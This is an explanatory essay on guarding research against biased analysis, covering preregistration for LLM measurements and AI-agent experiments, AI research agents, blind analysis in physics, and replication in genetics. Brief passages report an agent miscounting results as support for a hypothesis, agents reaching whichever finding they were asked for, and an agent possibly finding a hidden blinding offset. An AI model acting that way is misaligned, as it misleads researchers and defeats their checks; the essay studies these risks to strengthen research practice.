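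The final test ran once, on years of data that the project's operators had never read. A program applied the decision rule they had fixed in advance and printed that the project had failed it, so the team withdrew the claim that the test was meant to support and stopped work.

This is one project with no comparison group, and the people who built the checks also ran the project and reported on it. A conscientious team might have stopped in the same way with an ordinary plan. Zhou and Yu don't claim that their system improved the research, and they published only the verdict, so readers can't tell how badly the claim failed. When someone tried to view the help text for two of the enforcement scripts, the scripts ran in full and overwrote an encryption key, which made a sealed file permanently unreadable. The team had to reconstruct its unsealing procedure from a list of hashes.

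### Registering a study for the next model

Researchers also use language models as measuring instruments, for example to judge from people's food diaries whether they ate less after a diet programme. A researcher can get the model's answers at any time, so she can reword the question until the answers support her hypothesis, then register that wording and run it again as if she had never tried it.

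Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to prevent this:

1. The researcher develops her procedure on existing models, trying as many wordings and settings as she likes.
2. She registers the final procedure and the statistical test, together with a rule that defines which future models are eligible.
3. She waits until a company releases an eligible model.
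4. She runs the registered procedure on that model and reports the result.

A researcher can't tune the procedure to a model that doesn't exist yet. The rule for eligible models has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply to any new release. It also has to state when the researcher may discard a model, because otherwise she could reject an inconvenient one. In their registration, Thomas and colleagues accepted general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and discarded any model that gave unusable answers more than half the time.

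The idea was tested on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 configurations (combinations of wording and settings). Some configurations were slanted, such as one that described polished writing as possible evidence of AI authorship. Others only changed how random the answers were or gave the model ten items at once. A "hack" was any configuration that pushed the result past a fixed threshold in the direction an unscrupulous researcher would want.

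| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the model | Did a person or an AI write this review? | On which of two consecutive days did this person eat fewer calories? |
| Items | 100 reviews from 2020 | 100 pairs of days |
| True answer | No AI reviews | The second day, about half the time |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% judged to be AI | Second day chosen 53% of the time |
| Hacks | 23 | 44 |
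| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

In their notation, H(m, c) is 1 if configuration c produced a hack on model m and 0 if it did not. The mitigation rate is

#{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1},

where next(m, c) is the next released model that gave usable answers with that configuration, and the count leaves out cases with no later model.

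Fourteen of the 20 models already existed when the experiment was registered on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Seven configurations had produced hacks on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. That agrees with the earlier results, but all seven cases depend on the same pair of models, so they are much weaker evidence than seven independent tests would be.

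The mitigation rate should be judged against how often any configuration passes the threshold. In the food-diary task, 27% of hacks carried over to the next model, but 24% of all 184 usable combinations of model and configuration passed. A configuration that had worked on one model was therefore hardly more likely to pass on the next than one picked at random. The researcher gained almost nothing from her search, which is what the protocol is supposed to achieve.

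The threshold was also low. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31% of the time, so many of these hacks may have been due to chance. At the 5% significance level, a one-sided test would require 59 out of 100. Only two combinations reached 59%, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and neither did so on the next model. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold to detect small shifts, but it leaves very little evidence about hacks that would have produced a publishable p-value.

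In the peer-review task, some hacks exploited a weakness that several models shared. About 26% of hacks carried over, although only 12% of all combinations passed the threshold. Four of the six that carried over involved giving the model ten reviews at once, which raised the number of "AI" verdicts on several successive Claude and Gemini models. A researcher who noticed such a weakness could register it, hoping that the next model would share it. In simulations where the researcher chose the configuration with the strongest or most frequent past success, the protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks. It still stopped at least half when the eligible models were limited to a single company's, though some of these groups were very small.

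The protocol could also have made real effects harder to find. To check, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. They compared how often the next model confirmed an effect with how often the same model did on a fresh sample. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size, so any loss of power was too small to detect. The median wait for a new model was about ten days, but someone who accepted models from only one company would wait longer.

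Using a newer model would not replace registration, because four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one hack, which a researcher free to search would have found. A researcher might also register many configurations privately and report only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that another registry, OSF, makes registrations public after an embargo.

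They suggest that autonomous research systems follow the protocol whenever they use a language model to produce measurements. This would not help with the selection that Gunsilius and colleagues found, because there the agent chose among analyses of the same data. If a trial's participants show a chance improvement in sleep, a new model will find the same improvement. Using a new model protects only against tuning the answers, because it changes the answers but not the data.

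### When the agents are the subjects

Some researchers run behavioural experiments in which AI agents replace human participants in economic games or moral dilemmas. The agents supply the data, while a person usually designs and analyses the experiment. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Vaccaro (2026) argues that such studies need preregistration more than studies of people do, because each additional trial takes seconds and costs pennies.

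As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ran from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented the result as robust.

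Vaccaro's template asks the researcher to fix or disclose most of these choices before collecting data.

| Choice | What the researcher registers |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and the access date for models used online |
| Settings | Randomness, limits on length and time, and number of retries |
| Prompts | The full text, word for word, including any examples |
| Refusals and malformed answers | Whether to exclude them, retry or count them |
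| Main result | The outcome, the test and the decision rule, plus the version and prompt of any model that scores the answers |
| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and range of settings, with a commitment to report all of them |
| Pilot work | How many prompts and which models she tried, and whether the results shaped her hypotheses |

The template also accepts staged plans, with rules such as switching to harder questions if the agents get more than 90% of answers right in a pilot.

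The pilot history is the most useful addition for agents, since it covers the unrecorded runs that an ordinary plan leaves out. It depends entirely on the researcher's honesty, as does the template's declaration that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie but expects a dated record to make lying riskier. Thomas and colleagues' protocol requires less trust, because the model's release date shows that nobody outside the company that made it could have run the final experiment earlier. But the protocol can't specify an exact model version in advance, as Vaccaro's template requires, and researchers studying one particular model can't replace it with the next one.

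Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubted in 2023 that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, and points out that researchers already register literature reviews, which are also cheap to redo. Others argue that publishing the code is enough, but Vaccaro answers that the code doesn't reveal the prompts the researcher abandoned.

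Nobody has yet compared studies that used the template with studies that didn't. Adoption depends largely on conferences and journals. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, wrote that AI research venues did not require preregistration and argued that they should. Vaccaro asks venues to at least require authors to state whether they preregistered and, if not, why. Vaccaro also suggests that funders consider making preregistration a condition of grants, as some already do for clinical trials.

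### Freezing an analysis after a search

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system for AI-assisted brain-imaging research that separates the search from the test. Before a governed analysis runs, the researcher fills in a "commitment card" with the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success and failure, and the system seals the card with a hash. Afterwards, a review program labels each claim as accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred.

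In one project, the system searched for a better way to predict people's cognitive scores from brain scans in the Human Connectome Project, a large public dataset. It tried 116 methods, 104 of which returned scores. The best reached a correlation of 0.487 between predicted and actual cognitive scores. The researcher then froze a related method, which reached a median correlation of 0.332 over ten repeated splits of the data, compared with 0.235 for a reconstruction of a published method (p = 0.006). Luck in picking the best of about a hundred results probably explains some of the drop from 0.487, but the two figures come from different methods and rounds of testing, so it is unclear how much.

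The frozen method beat the published one, but the ten splits reused the people whose data had guided the search, so freezing the method did not make this a test on new data. The researcher also applied it to four other outcomes without retuning, and it beat the published method in 37 of 40 comparisons. But its predictions were better than guessing the average for only two of the five outcomes, cognition and tobacco use. After correction for multiple tests, the evidence that its advantage carried over to the four other outcomes was inconclusive.

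The second project tested its hypothesis on new sounds. It examined TRIBE, an AI model that predicts brain responses to video, sound and language. The system searched for pairs of sound categories that TRIBE's internal layers represent differently. The pair with the largest change, tools and voices, gave inconsistent results across sound collections, so the system proposed speech and tools instead. The researcher approved this pair and froze the hypothesis that the two categories move closer together in later layers. Three new sets of 48 sounds each met the criterion fixed in advance. Three of four further sound collections showed the same pattern, but the corrected test across collections was far from significant (p = 0.396). Four collections are too few to show whether the pattern is general.

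Chen and colleagues also ran the same coding agent without Brain Researcher. The agent completed substantial analyses but never froze a follow-up study. They caution that these sessions were not matched controls, so the comparison can't show that Brain Researcher caused the difference.

In a third project, collaborators supplied a hypothesis about brain connections in schizophrenia that predicted the direction of a difference. After a server fault, a general-purpose agent took over and counted every significant result as support, whichever direction it went, so nearly all the comparisons appeared to support the hypothesis. The review program missed the mistake, and a person found it by reading the code and outputs. With correct scoring, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. All the comparisons using two of the connectivity measures supported it, and none using the other two did.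 Stating the hypothesis in advance had not prevented the error, because the scoring program didn't check the predicted direction. Chen and colleagues then added an automatic check for it.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, notes that software routinely calculates p-values, but deciding whether a test is appropriate, has enough data and needs correction is not automated in the same way. A frozen plan can therefore lock in the wrong test, as in Devezer and colleagues' simulation.

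### Attempts at refutation

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, think more effort should go into trying to disprove a result than into restricting the analysis that produced it. They asked two agents to analyse the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood were less depressed, and the other had to find no relationship. Both could vary the analysis within defensible limits, and both succeeded.

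The two results conflict less than they appear to. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), or 0.0045 points per unit. The second agent's analysis was less precise. It estimated almost exactly zero per unit, but its confidence interval ran from −0.0050 to 0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The example still shows that an agent can report either an association or no association, depending on what it is asked to find.

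Fa and Culjak contrast this with writing software, where each version of a program either passes its tests or fails. Re-analysing a dataset has no such test, so further analysis mostly produces additional plausible stories. They propose that a claim from agent-assisted analysis of existing data should count as complete only after a serious attempt to refute it. People used to skip such checks because they took time, but an agent can both produce an analysis and try to refute it with very little effort. Publishers could require authors to submit a runnable copy of the analysis and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to break the main claim.

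Agents can already do some of this. *AIGS* (2024) described an early system with a separate agent that looked for a project's largest performance jumps, removed the change that seemed responsible and ran both versions several times. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a newer system that runs a sequence of tests on a hypothesis while controlling the overall false-positive rate. But POPPER has run only on existing databases, and its developers reported a case in which it accepted a genetic relationship that didn't exist. Fa and Culjak conclude that refutation eventually needs new experiments, perhaps in automated laboratories.

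Attempts to refute a claim can also be selective. An agent testing its own claim can choose weak checks, and Thomas and colleagues make the same objection to robustness tests that authors pick for themselves. Using a reviewer's agent removes the incentive to protect the claim but can create an incentive to refute it. An agent that tries hundreds of analyses will find a defensible one in which a real but modest effect disappears, as the second vitamin D agent did when asked for no relationship. The reviewer would need to specify beforehand which checks the agent will run and what result would count against the claim.

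## Blind analysis in particle physics and cosmology

Fa and Culjak's two vitamin D agents each knew which answer they were supposed to reach. Physicists worry that when they know what value a measurement ought to give, they steer their analysis toward it by accident. Many now use blind analysis, in which someone hides the result, or the data that would reveal it, until the analysts have finished choosing their methods. Unlike a preregistered plan, this leaves them free to explore and change their minds along the way.

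### Drift towards published values

Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in 1932, and ended his paper with a warning that it is "easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value". A physicist can't change nature, he wrote, but can look for the corrections that move a result in the desired direction. As a precaution, he asked his machinist to build the instrument with an angle close to but not exactly 340°, so that he couldn't calculate his answer without the true angle.

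Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, review evidence that accepted values have influenced physicists' measurements. Four measurements of the speed of light from 1930 to 1940 were about 17 km/s below the value that far more precise experiments later established. A 1957 study of these experiments suggested that an investigator keeps looking for errors until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops. Klein and Roodman call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common bias in their field.

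They also checked 20th-century measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron and the mass of the Λ particle. They compared each measurement with the average accepted at the time and with the value accepted in 2004. For this they used χ², the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and a reference value, with each distance divided by the measurement's stated uncertainty. If the measurements scatter around the reference value as much as their uncertainties predict, χ² is close to the number of degrees of freedom, which here is about the number of measurements. χ² was 131.2 for the earlier averages, with 83 degrees of freedom, and 249.7 for the 2004 values, with about 82. Overall, the measurements were closer to the averages accepted at the time than to the later, better values.

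This fits the idea of bias but doesn't prove it. Klein and Roodman picked the four quantities and say that their selection is biased. If successive teams had used the same technique, with the same undiscovered flaw, they would also have agreed with one another and missed the true value. Klein and Roodman also mention two sets of results whose close agreement other physicists find suspicious. The measured lifetimes of B mesons have a χ² of 4.5 with 13 degrees of freedom, and a value that low would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The solar neutrino results have a χ² of 70.2 with 81 degrees of freedom. A value that low would occur by chance about 20% of the time, so it is hardly evidence of bias.

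### How small choices create a signal

Particle physicists select the events they want to study with a series of cuts, which are rules such as a minimum energy. Often a wide range of settings for a cut works about equally well, so an analyst who can see the result may drift towards the settings that favour it. Suppose that N events contain no signal at all. Cut i should keep a fraction A_i of them, but the analyst's chosen setting happens to keep a slightly larger fraction A′_i in the region where a signal would appear. After m cuts, the apparent signal in standard deviations is

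S = (∏ A′_i/A_i − 1) × √(N ∏ A_i).

With 2,500 events and ten cuts that should each keep 90%, about 872 events should survive. If each cut keeps 1% more than it should, about 91 extra events survive and S is roughly 3. Chance would produce an excess that large only about once in a thousand searches. Klein and Roodman concede that a 1% bias in every cut is hard to reach. The number of events that pass the first cut normally varies by about 0.7%, so reaching 1% every time would take effort or a lucky fluctuation at the start.

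### Hiding the signal region

Physicists searching for a rare decay usually know where in the data it would show up, so they can hide that region (the "signal box"), tune their cuts on the events around it, and open the box at the end. Klein and Roodman credit the E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory with starting modern blind analysis around 1990. E791 looked for a decay of the neutral kaon into a muon and an electron. The team fixed its cuts using events outside the box, opened it and found nothing, so it published an upper limit on how often the decay happens.

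This works only if the team can predict, without looking inside the box, how many background events it should contain. If the box contains obvious background that a forgotten cut would have removed, the team can count those events and accept a weaker limit, or apply the cut and work out how that affects the statistics. It can't adjust the cuts to include or exclude individual events.

Hiding data can also cause researchers to miss a discovery. The physicist Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman about his team's search for a rare pion decay. The team concentrated on reducing backgrounds because an earlier experiment had set an upper limit of about one in a million on the decay's rate. Then another laboratory saw the decay at about one in ten thousand. Richter changed one setting and found a signal that had been visible from the first day.

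### Hiding an offset in the answer

When the goal is a precise number, a computer can add a secret constant to it. The KTeV experiment measured a quantity called ε′/ε, which describes a small difference between matter and antimatter. Two earlier experiments disagreed about its value by about 2.5 standard deviations, so the team had reasons to prefer one answer over another. Its program displayed

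(ε′/ε)_hidden = ±1 × ε′/ε + C,

with a random constant C and a random sign that nobody on the team knew. The constant hid the answer, and the sign hid whether a correction had raised or lowered it. KTeV had to remove the sign early to finish estimating its uncertainties, but it kept the constant until a week before announcing the result.

An offset is not enough if the answer is visible in a plot. BABAR, an experiment in California that studied B mesons, measured an asymmetry between the decay times of two kinds of meson that anyone could see by comparing their graphs. The team at first flipped one of the graphs and shifted both by a hidden amount. It later found that it could do its checks on a graph combining both kinds, where the asymmetry disappears.

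### Mixing in false events

Some results depend directly on a count of events, which an offset can't disguise. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada measured neutrinos from the sun by counting the neutrons they released in a tank of heavy water. Cosmic-ray particles also release neutrons, so the software normally discards everything detected in the 20 seconds after one passes. For its second measurement, the team kept some of these neutrons by leaving a short gap in that rule, and hid the gap's position and length from itself.

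Because events had only been added, the real count could not be higher than the displayed count. A low count might therefore have made analysts look harder for missing signals than for extra background. To prevent this, the team also removed a hidden share of all events, between 20% and 40%. The final result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, which agreed with the first measurement of 5.09 million well within the uncertainties.

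### The Muon g−2 experiment

A muon is a heavier, short-lived relative of the electron. It behaves like a tiny magnet, and its spin wobbles in a magnetic field. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured this wobble to determine a_μ = (g − 2)/2, where g is the strength of the magnet and would be exactly 2 if the muon did not interact with short-lived particles around it. A gap between the measured and predicted values could be a sign of undiscovered particles. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found such a gap, which grew to about 3.5 standard deviations as the theory improved. The Fermilab researchers knew both the predicted value and Brookhaven's.

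The team timed the wobble with a clock that should have ticked at 40 MHz. In March 2018, according to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?*, two of the laboratory's scientists from outside the collaboration set it to a frequency that only they knew. Gizmodo identifies them as Joe Lykken, the deputy director of research, and his deputy, Greg Bock. The clock ran at between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz, which is 25 to 75 parts per million too slow. This error was far larger than the 2.4 parts per million between the Brookhaven value and theory, so the analysts couldn't tell which of the two their own data agreed with. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) reports that the team covered and locked the clock's crate and that scientists from outside the collaboration checked it every week.

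Each analysis team also had its own software offset, to keep the teams' results from drifting towards one another. A team typed in a phrase, and a program turned it into a shift of up to about 24 parts per million. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) notes that the same phrase always gives the same shift, so a determined team could presumably have worked out its own. The clock was a stronger safeguard because nobody on the analysis teams had access to it.

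When the teams had finished, they switched to a common offset to compare their results while the clock frequency was still secret. Everyone had to agree before it was revealed. One team member told Scientific American that 170 people voted on a video call and that the papers were 90% written by then. At that meeting, on 25 February 2021, two leading members opened an envelope and entered the frequency. The result agreed with Brookhaven's, and the two results combined differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 standard deviations.

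Scientists from outside the collaboration set a new secret frequency before each run, and the collaboration published its results in three stages.

| Data from | Result released | a_μ, with later corrections | Uncertainty (parts per billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | April 2021 | 0.00116592051 | 460 |
| 2019–2020 | August 2023 | 0.00116592070 | 210 |
| 2021–2023 | June 2025 | 0.00116592071 | 139 |

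*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri et al., 2026) combines the three results into a value with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. By then the gap between measurement and prediction had shrunk to about 0.6 standard deviations, because the prediction had changed. The 2020 prediction relied on data from collisions between electrons and positrons, and a newer collision experiment disagreed with the older ones. The 2025 prediction replaced those data with large computer calculations of the strong nuclear force. Nobody has yet explained why the two methods differ. Blinding could guard against bias in the measurement but not in the prediction.

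### Changing a result after unblinding

While analysing the last and largest set of data, the muon team found three errors in results they had already unblinded and published. They had underestimated the effect of small, slow changes in the detectors' sensitivity, misjudged how a stray magnetic field varied across the ring, and got a sign wrong in one correction. The three fixes happened to shift the results in the same direction, moving the 2021 result by 50 parts per billion and the 2023 result by 98.

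Aguillard and colleagues list the corrections in their report and the size of each shift. Each shift was less than half of the published uncertainty, so the claim still held. The analysts knew their old results when they made the corrections, so these weren't strictly blind. But they settled all three before they unblinded the last dataset, so they couldn't have picked corrections to make the old results match the new one.

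They also disclosed that a block of data from the final year looked out of line with the rest. They searched for a fault, found none and kept the block. They report that including it shifts the result by 24 parts per billion.

Klein and Roodman think a team should fix an error it finds after unblinding, as long as the paper says which steps came afterwards. "There is no reason to publish a result known to be wrong", they write. A group at the University of California, Irvine, went further in a 1985 test of Newton's law of gravity. Someone outside the group kept the exact mass of one test weight secret until the analysis was complete. The group later improved its analysis and published both the improvements and the answer it had obtained before making them, so readers could see how much the changes had mattered.

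### LIGO's blind injections

The LIGO and Virgo detectors look for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, by measuring how far the waves move sets of mirrors. In September 2010, before anyone had detected a real wave, colleagues of the analysts secretly moved the mirrors to imitate the signal from two massive objects spiralling together. The analysts knew that someone might do this, but not when. In an earlier run, according to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), they didn't know whether there would be fake signals.

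The analysts found the 2010 signal but learned that it was fake only after finishing the search. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) removes it from the results and reports limits on how often real mergers happen.

The earlier exercise went less well. A fake signal arrived during ground vibration at one of the sites, and a data-quality rule excluded that stretch of data. The organisers revealed the details before the team had checked the excluded periods for strong candidates, so the team already knew the signal was fake when they followed it up. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports the mishap.

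Unlike the false neutrons at Sudbury, these injections test whether a team can recognise a real signal and whether its checks work under realistic conditions. They also give the team a reason to be careful about announcing a discovery, since any candidate might be fake. They don't measure how often a team would report noise as a discovery, and two signals are too few to show how often it would miss a real one.

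### Blinding a survey of the sky

The Dark Energy Survey photographed galaxies from a telescope in Chile. Matter between a galaxy and the telescope bends the galaxy's light and slightly distorts its apparent shape. Cosmologists use the pattern of distortions to estimate how much matter the universe contains and how clumpy that matter is. Other surveys have already published estimates, so the team has expectations that could bias its analysis.

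*Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2021) describes three layers of blinding. The team altered the catalogue of galaxy shapes, then the statistics it calculated from the catalogue, and finally hid the numbers on the axes of its plots. For the second layer, a program calculated what the statistics would be under two sets of cosmological parameters, Θ_ref and Θ_ref + ΔΘ, and added the difference to the real ones:

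d_blind = d_real + d(Θ_ref + ΔΘ) − d(Θ_ref).

Here d is the list of statistics. The altered statistics are still consistent with one another, as those of a real universe would be, so the team could check them for errors, but fitting them gives parameters that are wrong by about ΔΘ.

Hiding plot axes is the weakest form of blinding. *Blinding multi-probe cosmological experiments* (2019) explains that experienced analysts learn how the statistics relate to the final parameters and can guess which way a change has moved the answer. Blinding earlier makes guessing harder, but altering the photographs is probably impossible, and altering the catalogue becomes impractical once a survey combines several kinds of measurement.

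### The evidence that blinding works

Klein and Roodman say there is only circumstantial evidence that experimenters' expectations have biased past measurements. There is even less evidence that blinding reduces such bias. They describe no experiment that analysed the same data both blind and openly, and their study of past measurements doesn't compare blind results with others. Repeating that study on results from blind experiments would be a reasonable test. If blinding works, those results should be no closer to the earlier averages than to the values physicists eventually settle on.

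The muon result is some evidence that a blind analysis can confirm an earlier measurement, since stopping bias can't explain an agreement that nobody could see until the end. It doesn't show what would have happened without blinding, so the case for blinding rests mainly on the reasoning that people can't steer a result towards a value they don't know, and that blinding usually takes only modest effort. Researchers could easily test the effect of blinding on AI agents by running the same agent many times with the answer visible and many times with it hidden.

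Social psychologist MacCoun and Nobel-winning physicist Perlmutter (2015) called in *Nature* for other fields to adopt blind analysis. They argue that it also exposes researchers to unexpected patterns, which makes them more creative and more critical of their methods, and that it teaches students to be sceptical of their own results. Psychologists have since proposed it as an alternative to preregistration. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that it needs at least two people, a data manager who hides the outcome and an analyst who designs the analysis.

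### When blinding is practical

The physics collaborations have several advantages that most researchers lack. They are large enough to separate the people who analyse the data from those who hold the hidden information, and to have a wider group decide when to reveal it. They can usually predict from theory what a signal should look like, and they can develop an analysis on simulations or on nearby data that contain no signal.

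Blinding also fails if the analysts can find the secret. The muon team's software offsets depended partly on its members not looking, and an AI research agent that can read every file on its computer might find the offset without trying to cheat. The secret would have to be kept out of the agent's reach, as the clock frequency was kept out of the team's. Terms from blind analysis can also be used loosely. *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014) notes that physicists now talk about "opening the box" even for analyses that are not strictly blind.

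Blinding with an offset suits measurements of an effect's size. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), physicists don't use it for significance tests of whether an effect exists. In a randomised trial, hiding which participants received the treatment blinds such a test.

Blinding is hardest when nobody knows what form the signal will take. Physicists looking for a new particle can't hide the signal region if they don't know the particle's mass. An AI agent exploring a dataset with dozens of outcomes has the same problem. Klein and Roodman think only one of the methods they review can readily help when the signal's form is unknown: developing the analysis on part of the data and applying it to the rest.

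## Separate discovery and replication samples in genome-wide association studies

Geneticists who study a disease often don't know which part of the genome affects it. Like physicists looking for a particle of unknown mass, they can't hide the place where the signal will appear. Instead they search one group of people for DNA variants that are more common among patients, then test the few they find in a second group. They adopted this routine after an earlier approach produced many findings that did not hold up.

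### Candidate genes

In the 1990s and early 2000s, reading DNA was expensive, so researchers picked a gene that seemed relevant to a disease and compared a few variants in it between patients and healthy people. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) counted more than 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Only 6 of the 166 associations studied at least three times had replicated consistently, meaning, according to *Genetics in psychiatry*, that at least 75% of the follow-up studies were positive.

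Well over half of the other 160 associations had been found again at least once, so one successful repeat was weak evidence. Some were probably real but small. A later analysis pooled 301 studies of 25 associations and found support for 8 of them.

Depression researchers kept working on candidate genes for much longer. They favoured the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. In the early 2000s, Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with a short version of part of this gene. The report had more than 8,000 citations by July 2018.

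Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested 18 genes that had each featured in at least ten papers on depression. They preregistered the analyses and used samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, they tested whether the most studied variant was associated with eight measures of depression and whether trauma or poverty changed its effect. Their significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, was lenient because it did not correct for the number of outcomes. One variant passed on one measure, about what chance would produce in that many tests, and no interaction with trauma or poverty passed. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes.

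Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely to detect the genes' effects. Border and colleagues simulated a dataset in which a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the traumatic experiences. Even with that much error, a sample the size of theirs would almost always have detected effects large enough for the small studies to find.

The small studies had little chance of detecting real effects. The strongest variant in a large study of depression raises the odds of the illness by about 4% per copy, and detecting it 80% of the time at the 5% significance level takes about 34,100 people. A review of 103 studies of genes and environments found a median sample of 345. With 345 people, that variant would give a significant result about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a variant with no effect. Yet 96% of the new findings in those studies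 were significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate them.

### The threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸

By the mid-2000s, laboratories could cheaply read hundreds of thousands of variants per person. A genome-wide association study tests each one for a link with a disease or trait, so researchers don't have to guess which gene is involved. If none of a million variants had an effect, a 5% threshold would still produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million and require p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, which lowers the expected number of false positives to 0.05 per study. An estimate must then be about 5.45 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 at the 5% threshold.

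Modern studies often test more than a million variants, but people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the tests are not all independent. One million is a rough estimate of the number of independent tests among common variants in people of European descent. *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication* (Huffman, 2018) notes that recent papers recommend significance thresholds between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹, depending on ancestry, how the DNA is read and how rare the variants are.

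### The replication requirement

In 2006 the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute assembled a working group of researchers and journal editors. Chanock and colleagues published its advice in *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association* (2007). The group recommended that a replication study use an independent sample large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect, and that it study a similar population and the same or a very similar trait. The study should also test the same variant, or one that people almost always inherit with it, and report the results for every variant tested.

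These details matter because researchers can be selective in a replication too. A study of Irish families linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia, and independent European studies reported confirming the link, but the studies linked different versions of the gene to the disease. If any variant in a gene counts as a replication, a repeat study has many chances to succeed. The group also allowed a more lenient threshold for variants that seemed likely to matter, if researchers declared it before the analysis.

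The group allowed researchers to publish a first report without a replication if they stressed that the finding was preliminary. It also accepted other evidence when a disease was too rare to supply a second sample or when repeating the study would be unethical. But journals often required replication evidence, according to Huffman, and *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* reports that reviewers commonly judged these studies by whether they included it.

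### The winner's curse

A variant that only just passes a strict threshold has usually had some luck. Chance makes some estimates too high and others too low, and the high ones are more likely to pass. Geneticists call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. Palmer and Pe’er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*, use a formula for it. If β is the true effect, s the standard error and c the threshold in standard errors, the average estimate among results that pass is

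β + s × [f(β/s − c) − f(−β/s − c)] / [F(β/s − c) + F(−β/s − c)],

where f is the height of the normal curve and F is the area to the left of a point under it.

Suppose a first study of 10,000 people tests a variant whose true effect is 4 standard errors. The variant has about a 7% chance of passing the threshold of 5.45 standard errors. If it passes, its estimated effect will average about 5.9 standard errors, 47% too high.

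The researchers now plan a replication with an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05. If they base the sample size on the estimated effect, they will recruit about 2,300 people. The true effect requires about 4,900, so with 2,300 the replication would fail more than half the time even though the association is real. If they test 20 variants and lower the threshold to 0.05/20, they need about 9,300 people.

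### How often findings replicate

Palmer and Pe'er collected 332 papers on traits measured on a scale, such as height, that had attempted a replication. In the 100 papers that reported enough data to check, 48% of 1,652 associations reached p < 0.05 in the replication sample. The original estimates implied that 91% would, or 54% after correcting for the winner's curse.

Most of the remaining gap came from two problems. Some papers reported the largest number of people available for any variant rather than the number tested for each one, so their replications seemed more powerful than they were. Others tested the variant in people from a different continent, where it may not be inherited with the variant that causes the effect. In the 39 papers without either problem, the corrected estimates predicted that 458 of 707 associations would replicate, and 457 did.

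So about a third of the findings failed to replicate even in the well-reported papers, but that doesn't mean a third were false, because many of the replication samples were too small. The close match doesn't establish that every association was real either, because the correction pulls barely significant estimates towards zero and so already predicts that many of them will fail to replicate. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, also found that the winner's curse often can't fully explain low replication rates, and their model includes differences between studies as well.

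Border and colleagues similarly looked in a separate sample for the 16 strongest associations from a genome-wide study of depression. Three replicated at their threshold, within the two to seven they had expected given a median 14% chance of detecting each one. Their failure to confirm the candidate genes is much more informative, because they had almost no chance of missing effects as large as the earlier papers had claimed.

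Replication rates are higher when researchers count only associations that their sample should be able to detect. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* cites an early study that replicated 66% of such associations using health records, and later work that replicated 76% to 85% in several biobanks (large collections of DNA and health data). *Genome-wide association study of cerebellar volume* compares how many of its 37 leading variants replicated with the number expected after correcting for the winner's curse. This comparison is a better test than the percentage alone.

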